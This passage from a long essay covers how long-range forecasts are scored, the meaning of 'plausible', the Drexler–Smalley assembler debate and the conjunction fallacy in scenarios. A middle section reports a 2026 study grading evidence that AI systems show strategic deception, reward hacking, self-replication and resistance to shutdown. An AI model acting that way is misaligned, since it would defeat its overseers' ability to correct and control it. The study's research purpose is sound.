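The last two rows of the table go well beyond the 20 years that Farmer and Lafond tested, and at such horizons it matters that the model sets no minimum cost. If solar panels kept to their trend for a century after 2013, a 400-watt panel would cost about a cent and a half. Even 39 times that is 60 cents, which would hardly pay for the glass. The model's range therefore covers the errors of a trend that continues, but not the chance that the trend reaches a limit. The test was also easier than real forecasting in one respect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66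 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

### Scoring lists of predicted inventions

Many long-range forecasts are about whether something will exist, and researchers score these afterwards by asking experts. Kahn and Wiener's book, which contains their surprise-free projection, also lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to "What?", for a baffling one. About 45 per cent had an average rating of 2 ("Okay") or better, which counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business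 were among the best rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

How bad a 45 per cent success rate is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, which could mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations or only that they thought each had a good chance. Muehlhauser settles the question with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so everything on the main list should have had a chance above 83 per cent. The inference is sound if they used the phrase carefully, though they also denied that the book was an attempt to predict. On that reading they were badly overconfident, and would have been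 well calibrated if they had given each item on the main list a 45 per cent chance.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, against less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to trends already under way in 1967, when the capabilities of computers and communications were rising steadily and their costs were falling. Forecasters could extend those trends, but they had no comparable trend for hibernation.

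Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much better record. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a gap similar to the one Albright found.

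Kott and Perconti's scoring rules affect how much the 0.76 means. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. They chose this rule because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as on technology, which is reasonable, but it makes forecasts more likely to count as true. They also removed statements too vague to judge and turned hedged statements ("it is possible, if sufficient progress is made") into flat ones, so the scores cannot test calibration. A few of the forecasts contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. The study also did not count important technologies that none of the five sources foresaw. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap and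 consider such missed technologies as serious as false alarms.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts on when the event happened as well as whether it did. A forecast passed only if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would pass if the event came between 2004 and 2016. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. Fye's team excluded forecasts beyond 20 years as outliers. Of nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Events came earlier than forecast as often as they came later.

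The gap between 76 and 14 per cent is therefore weak evidence that military forecasters are better than others. A technology that arrived ten years ahead of schedule would count as a success for Kott and Perconti and usually as a failure for Fye's team. The looser rule may suit a government deciding whether to fund research at all, but a factory owner deciding when to replace machinery needs the stricter one.

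### A 25-year test with probabilities

None of those studies scored stated probabilities. The longest test that did is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which used forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries would lose territory to secession or change their borders with a neighbour.

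Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with a simple rule that always predicts the true average rate of change for the period. The rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The table shows average Brier scores. "Specialists" are people who had worked professionally on the topic in question.

| Question and horizon | How often it happened | Simple rule | Specialists | Other forecasters |
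|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons still clearly beat the rule after 25 years. On average, they had given a 72 per cent chance to countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and a 9 per cent chance to those that did not, while the other forecasters had given 52 and 13 per cent. When specialists put a country's chances above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, about half as often as the other forecasters. Specialist knowledge brought no advantage in forecasting border changes. Everyone's lead over the rule on borders had shrunk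 by the 25-year mark, when specialists gave the changes that happened an average chance of only 37 per cent.

The specialists' edge on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The score equals calibration error, plus a term for how uncertain the events were, minus resolution. Specialists and others were about equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 and 0.003, which correspond to a typical gap of about five percentage points between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies. But the specialists' resolution was twice as high, at 0.046 against 0.023.

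The test was small, as Tetlock's team acknowledges. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear declaration, so the specialists' success rests on three countries. Only four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters had about a minute per country and could choose only multiples of 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock's team also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The results show that some 25-year forecasts can beat a well-informed simple rule, but not how common such cases are. Forecasts of which party will govern a country in 25 years would probably have done far worse.

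The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists put it at 5 per cent and the others at 13 per cent. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A single outcome cannot show whether the risk in those years was 5 per cent, 13 per cent or one in a million. For rare disasters, Tetlock's team recommends a logarithmic score, −ln(f) when the event happens, because it penalises false reassurance more heavily. When a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, hardly worse than the 0.81 of someone who gave it 10 per cent. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3.

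### The dispute over vague predictions

Most old forecasts are harder to judge than Tetlock's questions, which he wrote to be scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether the second came true depends on what counts as reliable. Old forecasts also seldom come with probabilities, or with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show how hard the question was. Muehlhauser commissioned Carie Mullins, a co-author of the Fye study, to do a follow-up, for which she set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

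Two writers looked at records of this kind and reached opposite conclusions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether a poor record should make people dismiss long-range arguments about advanced AI. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder Muehlhauser worked for. He asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with a horizon of 30 years or more.

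| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous and near misses | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the first of these percentages and called the overall record "fine", with Asimov impressive and Heinlein poor. The programmer Dan Luu objected in 2022 that near misses should count as wrong. Some predictions in the middle column really are ambiguous, and Luu would not count them all as wrong, so a fair figure lies between the two percentages. His stronger objection is that Arb marked some predictions as clearly right although nothing could have shown them wrong. One was that people "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to its fullest. Others were only that a trend already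 under way would become more noticeable.

Luu scored a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and counted only predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu scored the predictions behind that claim at 7 per cent. Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, and several others had made too few predictions that could be judged. A common fault was to extend exponential growth without asking what caused it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the worldwide increase at the time at about 0.3 years per year, much of it from poorer countries catching up. The engineer Steve Yegge, who wrote about an industry he worked in, scored 50 per cent,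 but Luu chose him from memory and says this may bias the comparison.

Luu is right that a prediction nothing could refute should not count as a success. But it is still unclear how good futurists are, because the two writers scored different people, and futurists may get onto lists of famous ones by making bold claims. Both writers also relied on hit rates, which mean little without a baseline. Getting 44 per cent right would be a poor result for Asimov if experts in 1964 had thought half of his predictions obvious, but a remarkable one if they had thought most of them fanciful.

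Arb tried to address this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. These results are the best evidence for Karnofsky's view, because they suggest that Asimov and Clarke did more than repeat what everyone expected. But the raters had to guess how obvious each prediction had seemed decades earlier, and they could easily find out what had happened since. Karnofsky also distinguishes overconfident forecasts from useless ones, and that distinction holds however the vague predictions are judged. Kahn and Wiener were probably overconfident about their list, but a reader in 1967 who halved their probabilities would have had a reasonable guide to how many of the innovations would arrive.

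### Where the checked record ends

How far ahead forecasts have been tested depends on how strict the scoring is. Farmer and Lafond checked cost forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and Tetlock's team checked probability forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Kott and Perconti describe a study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 forecasts made in 1981 proved right 30 years later, and Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener covers 33 years. The longest-range predictions in Arb's collection, such as those Asimov made in 1964 about 2014, were scored about 50 years later, but only a handful of them are both difficult and dated.

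More results will come, but slowly. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. In his first yearly review, Brooks (2019) promised to score them every January without editing the originals. Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat by 2047 and by 2097. Specialists and others gave similar answers, about 30 per cent for 2047 and 40 per cent for 2097. Nobody can fully score those answers until the end of the century. A probability for the year 2300 extends about eleven times as far ahead as any that these researchers have scored.

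## Plausible futures: changes that present knowledge allows

Forecasters who cannot defend a probability for an event in 2300 can still ask whether it could happen. Plausible futures need no new science, but someone still has to build, adopt or decide something. Engineers would have to build a tube railway between continents, and airlines would have to adopt hydrogen aircraft, which have flown only as prototypes. Parliaments could already ban private cars by a vote alone.

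Defining plausible futures as those that present knowledge allows works much better for machines than for societies. Conservation of energy rules out a car that runs forever without fuel, but no finding in political science is firm enough to rule out a world government in 2100 or an absolute monarch in France. Nearly every political future therefore counts as plausible, and a shorter list requires a further test.

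### Tests of plausibility and where they disagree

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, pointed out that scenario writers often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably. *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) found no consensus on what "plausible" means or how to apply it. Most accounts use one or more of five tests: fit with background knowledge, a known mechanism, precedent, internal consistency, and credibility to an audience.

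Voros's definition relies on background knowledge, which in practice means the knowledge of whoever is judging. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, review psychological research in which people compared a statement with what they already believed. Those beliefs ranged from facts and theories to a gut feeling for how things work. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, concluded that plausibility combines a judgement of how likely an event is with a judgement of how good the knowledge behind that estimate is. They recommend stating the two separately and giving the likelihood as a range of probabilities. An engineer might give the tube railway a 1 to 20 per cent chance by 2200, and add that knowledge of vacuum pumps is strong while knowledge of travel demand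 in 2200 is weak. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) instead requires enough evidence to make a scenario "occurrable", and tests this standard on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

The second test requires a chain of causes, as Taylor did when he required logical steps from today to the planning date. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) automates this test. An analyst lists the events that can occur, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The program then searches for every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events. One trial began with relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Six countries form fifteen pairs, each at war or at peace, which makes 32,768 possible combinations. The rules left eight scenarios, in which five of the fifteen pairs went to war. Those five pairs included all three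 that were actually at war by January 2026, but the researchers wrote the rules after those wars had begun. A similar trial on shipping generated the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

Abdelwahed and colleagues treat internal consistency as a separate requirement. In their example from the 1973 oil crisis, a scenario contradicts itself if the cartel has broken up but is still enforcing an embargo. Consistency alone is little evidence that a scenario could happen, since a novel about faster-than-light travel can also be consistent.

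Precedent alone does not make a scenario plausible. Cities once ran horse-drawn buses, so they clearly work, but in *(Im)Plausibility2* the philosopher Alfred Nordmann regards them as implausible public transport today. He counts a scenario as plausible only if it is feasible, people can imagine it without much effort, and they would not be terribly surprised if it came about. Feasibility here includes money, law and public acceptance as well as engineering. By these criteria, a tunnel under the Atlantic is also implausible. The table applies the five tests to both cases.

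| Test | Horse-drawn buses return to London | Railway tunnel under the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Nothing known rules it out | Nothing known rules it out |
| Known mechanism | The buses work, but nobody can say why the city would switch | Engineers know how to tunnel, but nobody can say who would pay |
| Precedent | Strong | Weak: the longest undersea tunnels are about 50 kilometres long |
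| Internal consistency | Passes if the scenario explains what happened to motor vehicles | Passes |
| Credibility | Fails | Fails with Nordmann, may pass with an audience of engineers |

By the definition at the start of this section, both futures are plausible, because neither needs a discovery. The two tests that separate the cases most, precedent and credibility, both depend on when they are applied. A Londoner in 1890 would have found horse-drawn buses credible and a scheduled flight to New York absurd. What an audience would find surprising is better evidence about the audience than about the future, but credibility is still useful to a planner who has to hold an audience's attention. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014), an account of a national project on nanotechnology scenarios, treats plausibility as something that has to be worked out during the project.

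Nordmann also warns about judgements of plausibility that depend on other such judgements. The claim that doctors will cure many genetic diseases once they can control gene expression with atomic precision assumes that a breakthrough will happen, even if the claim sounds reasonable. Nordmann calls this plausibility squared, because a reader has to accept both the imagined world and the event inside it. He suggests restating such claims as claims about the present, or treating the imagined world as a thought experiment without asking whether it will arrive.

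### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed exploratory engineering, a way of making claims about distant technology that depend only on present knowledge. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) is the longest example. An exploratory engineer studies what the laws of physics would let a factory make if it had better tools, without the ordinary requirement that the product can be made now and at a price someone will pay.

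The designer starts with a function, such as moving a molecule to a chosen spot, and looks for a device that could perform it using only established physics and parts whose behaviour existing models can calculate, even if other parts would perform better. Each quantity gets a safety margin larger than the uncertainty in the model. If the design still works with these margins, the designer can conclude that a device at least this good can exist, but not when it could be built, what it would cost or whether anyone will build it. Later engineers would probably build something better that looks quite different.

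Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, published in Russia in 1903, showed that known physics allowed spaceflight. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full weight divided by its empty weight. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. The full rocket must therefore weigh about eight times as much as the empty one, so roughly seven-eighths of it must be propellant, which is difficult but not absurd. The first satellite flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's publication, a delay that the equation could not have predicted.

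Drexler's own subject was machinery made of molecules, where heat is a worry because it keeps everything vibrating. The tip of a molecular arm strays from its intended position with a standard deviation of √(kT/s) in each direction, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and s the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, and a tip that strayed sideways by half that distance might act on the wrong atom. The chance of this at any given moment is about one in 150 million, or about one in 24 million billion for an arm twice as stiff.

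The accuracy of the model matters less when the design has a margin. By the same calculation, a designer who knows the stiffness only to within a factor of two can aim for 20 newtons per metre and still have an error rate no worse than one in 150 million.

A margin covers quantities that the designer knows to be uncertain, but not effects that nobody thought of, such as an unwanted reaction between two parts. Offering several designs for each function helps, because the claim holds if any one of them works. If each of three designs had a 30 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be less than 3 per cent. But designs by one person using one set of models tend to share flaws, and a complete machine needs all its functions to work at once.

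### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the idea famous before the calculations appeared. It described "assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules and bond them at chosen positions to build almost any stable object from its atoms up, including more assemblers. *Nanosystems* applied the method to a less romantic version, in which rows of fixed molecular machines work in a vacuum like equipment in a factory.

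Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the idea of assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He wrote that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material, so assemblers would be useful only if they could copy themselves. He also argued that controlling a chemical reaction would mean holding every atom involved, between five and fifteen of them in a space about a nanometre across. The machine's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they were moving would bond to them.

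Drexler replied in an open letter that none of his proposals included such fingers, and the two continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. A ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins, positions one reactive part of a molecule, and the reaction then proceeds by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes show that machines can assemble molecules according to a programme.

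Smalley took this as agreement that the fingers would not work, and raised a different objection. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. He asked what would guide the reaction without water, since pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction but seldom the one the chemist wants. Drexler answered that mechanical control would guide it. If a stiff machine in a vacuum holds a molecule away from everything except its target, few other reactions are possible.

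Drexler had the better of the first exchange, because his designs did not use the fingers Smalley described. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since chemists had been running enzymes in nearly dry solvents since the 1980s. But his question about guidance addressed the weakest part of Drexler's case. The designs in *Nanosystems* needed a set of reactions that would build stiff materials reliably, millions of times over, and in 2003 hardly anyone had tested one. An early step came in 1999, when Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom, at 13 degrees above absolute zero. In 2003 a team in Osaka used mechanical force alone to remove single atoms from a silicon surface and put them back. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle calculated the behaviour of nine molecular tools that could together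 build diamond, but the work was purely computational.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council committee accepted that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies they would eventually reach. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the models to demonstrations.

The committee's finding suggests splitting the claim. It is plausible that some machine can assemble objects with atomic precision, since the ribosome provides both a precedent and a mechanism. A desktop factory that makes diamond parts by the kilogram would also break no known law, but it depends on chemistry that nobody has shown to work at that scale. The factory is plausible if the missing chemistry is only a matter of know-how, but it belongs among possible futures if that chemistry counts as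 unknown science. The Moon landing raised the same choice. The fact that nobody has yet built such a factory doesn't count against a method that set no date for it.

### Plausibility ratings in AI risk

Researchers who assess risks from artificial intelligence use "plausible" in a sense that has little to do with the cone. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define plausibility as the strength and direction of the available evidence, and state that it is not a probability. Loss of control means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among the risks that companies must assess.

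The researchers graded studies of individual AI properties rather than whole scenarios. They drew on earlier writing about how control might fail to identify eight properties that an AI system would need for that to happen, then examined 19 studies that had tested for them. Three researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided the final score.

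A single "insufficient" score made a study's evidence speculative. Mostly "caution" scores made it weakly plausible if the study had found the property and weakly implausible if it had not. Two or more "reasonable" scores made it highly plausible or highly implausible on the same basis. The team then graded each property from its studies. A high grade needed one strong study and none pointing the other way, and evenly matched evidence counted as speculative. The team also worked out what stricter and more lenient scorers might have concluded.

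| Property | Studies | Grade | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without supervision) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that suited training but not use) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
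| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what is happening to it) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
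| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some of the 19 studies tested several properties, so together they produced 25 judgements. Only one judgement received a high grade, and it was negative because the models failed a well-designed set of tests for situational awareness. Two positive studies kept situational awareness from being graded highly implausible overall. Autonomous replication was graded speculative because its two studies disagreed, although neither was poor.

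Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", based on the evidence on each property separately. They don't combine the grades, because no tested model shows how the properties would work together. They also note that the studies cover systems from mid-2025 and earlier. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the low grade for situational awareness is a poor guide to them.

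The scheme has a bias that its designers partly acknowledge. An experiment that let a model actually escape would be irresponsible, so there may never be convincing evidence from realistic conditions for the most dangerous properties. Under the team's rules, "reasonable" scores on the other two questions are still enough for a high grade, but no positive study achieved both.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, uses "plausible" in a sense closer to the cone's. It describes four scenarios. In the first, progress stalls at about the level of late 2025. In the second, it slows, and systems become useful assistants for tasks that take people hours or days. In the third, it continues, and systems complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people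 at most or all kinds of mental work. The paper calls all four plausible because it finds the evidence insufficient to discount any of them, and it assigns no probabilities because the future course of AI is too uncertain. The experts consulted for the paper agreed, and had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace. The title uses "possible" for the same futures, the interchangeable use that van der Helm complained of.

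Such a list goes out of date quickly. The paper relied on information up to October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so progress can now stall only at a higher level than the first scenario describes. In the five scenarios of the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, progress slows, continues or takes off, but never stops. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) quotes the government's description of them as a way of exploring "plausible AI futures". Both lists fit the cone's definition, since present knowledge doesn't settle whether progress could stop.

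### No agreed threshold

The two uses of "plausible" in AI put the burden of proof in opposite places. Hobbs and colleagues keep a scenario on the list until evidence excludes it, so the list gets longer the less anyone knows. Uuk and colleagues require good evidence before raising a grade, and without it a claim stays at "speculative". The Atlantic tunnel would be plausible under the first rule but no better than "speculative" under the second, since nobody has run a study of it. Readers who see only the word "plausible" cannot tell which rule was applied.

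"Plausible" is also ambiguous in law. In *What Does It Mean to be «Plausible»?*, Dahlman found twelve meanings of the word in statements about legal evidence. Dahlman argues that probability can express all of them, and that using such an ambiguous word as a standard of proof threatens the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. The same danger of inconsistency arises when two ministries each ask their advisers for "plausible" threats and then compare the lists to divide a budget, because the advisers may understand the word differently.

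People's judgments of what is plausible differ even when they are given the same instructions. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 non-specialists, recruited online, a diagram of the causes of Covid deaths and a recent monthly figure of 2,989 deaths in England. They asked some of them for a plausible high figure for a month about half a year later. Among those who saw the more complicated diagram, the answers averaged about 12,000 with a standard deviation of about 21,000, so a few people must have gone far above the rest. Experts' answers would probably have varied less, but the word "plausible" would not have given them an upper limit either.

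Some scenario planners deliberately set no threshold for plausibility. If plausibility does not rank scenarios, as Abdelwahed and colleagues assume, a group can discuss an uncomfortable future without first agreeing on its odds. This becomes a problem when somebody has to choose between scenarios, as happened when climate researchers came to judge their highest emissions scenario implausible. A planner can fix the problem by setting a limit, such as excluding anything with less than a one in a thousand chance by 2100, but that brings back the probability estimates that the word "plausible" was supposed to make unnecessary.

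## Why a plausible scenario need not be a probable one

Scenario writers make a future plausible mostly by explaining it. They add causes, dates and consequences until a reader can follow a path from the present to the outcome. But every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so the story becomes less probable even as it becomes more convincing.

The arithmetic behind this is the conjunction rule. The probability that A and B both happen can never exceed the probability of A alone, because every future that contains both also contains A:

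P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a planner gives tube trains a 10 per cent chance of crossing the Atlantic by 2200. The planner expects a fuel shortage to have grounded the airlines first in three out of ten of those futures, so the chance of both events is 3 per cent. If the planner also expects six governments to share the cost of the railway in half of the futures with both events, the chance of all three is 1.5 per cent. Yet the scenario with all three is probably the easiest to believe, because it explains why people would give up aircraft and who would pay for the railway.

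*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests counting the details that readers' favourite futurists add to predictions. The count is only a rough guide, because a detail that is nearly certain given the rest of the story, such as trains carrying luggage, barely lowers the prediction's probability.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's judgements obey the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. When asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". They seem to have judged how well each description fitted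 Linda, and the feminist detail improved the fit.

Some participants may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller more likely. The error rate was 56 per cent among students choosing which statement to bet on, and 36 per cent among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Other psychologists still attribute part of the result to how people interpret such questions in ordinary conversation.

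The experiments on forecasts avoid that problem, because each person saw only one version of a question. In a group of 245 students, half estimated the chance of a flood in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. In July 1982 the psychologists put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. The table shows the average estimates (geometric means).

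| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

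Forecasters judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations more than three times as likely as other forecasters judged a break alone, although a break could also happen without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already brings higher prices to mind. On that account, a detail raises an estimate most when it supplies a cause the reader had not thought of.

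No individual forecaster broke the rule, since nobody judged both versions. The two groups' figures cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have had good reason to give a higher estimate, because the scenario alerted them to a real danger that the others overlooked. In that case, 0.14 per cent was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which group's estimate was wrong.

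Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities, partly because scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than it is. A plan with ten independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to work, fails about 40 per cent of the time. But because each step is likely to work, any particular story of failure sounds far-fetched, while the story of success sounds natural.

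People make this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. Psychologists asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, yet 65 per cent of students gave it the higher figure. When the psychologists asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent made the error, and when they also asked how many of the men were over 55, only 11 per cent did. A scenario team could use the same method by imagining 100 versions of the coming century and estimating how many contain the outcome, and how many of those reach it by the route the scenario describes.

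### Experts who imagined the break-up of Canada

Consultants sell scenario exercises partly as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that managers who imagine several futures will become less sure of the one they expect. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts considered scenarios about the Japanese economy and the disintegration of Canada, moving from a vague possibility to increasingly specific stories. In one, Quebec secedes, the isolated Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States.

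Before the scenario exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100 per cent, as they should when the outcomes cover every possibility and only one can happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts had raised their estimates for the stories they imagined without lowering the others enough to compensate.

Tetlock also divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events by one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the exercise affected them more, and most of all when they judged subjects they specialised in. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and grew with the amount of detail. Hedgehogs' habit of dismissing stories that did not fit their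 theories partly protected them.

The two groups also corrected their totals differently. Hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during it. Suppose an expert begins by giving Canada an 80 per cent chance of staying together and a 20 per cent chance of breaking up. After imagining several kinds of break-up, the expert still gives 80 per cent to unity but a combined 78 per cent to the break-ups, for a total of 158. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100, but the chance of a break-up has risen from 20 to 49 per cent without any new evidence.

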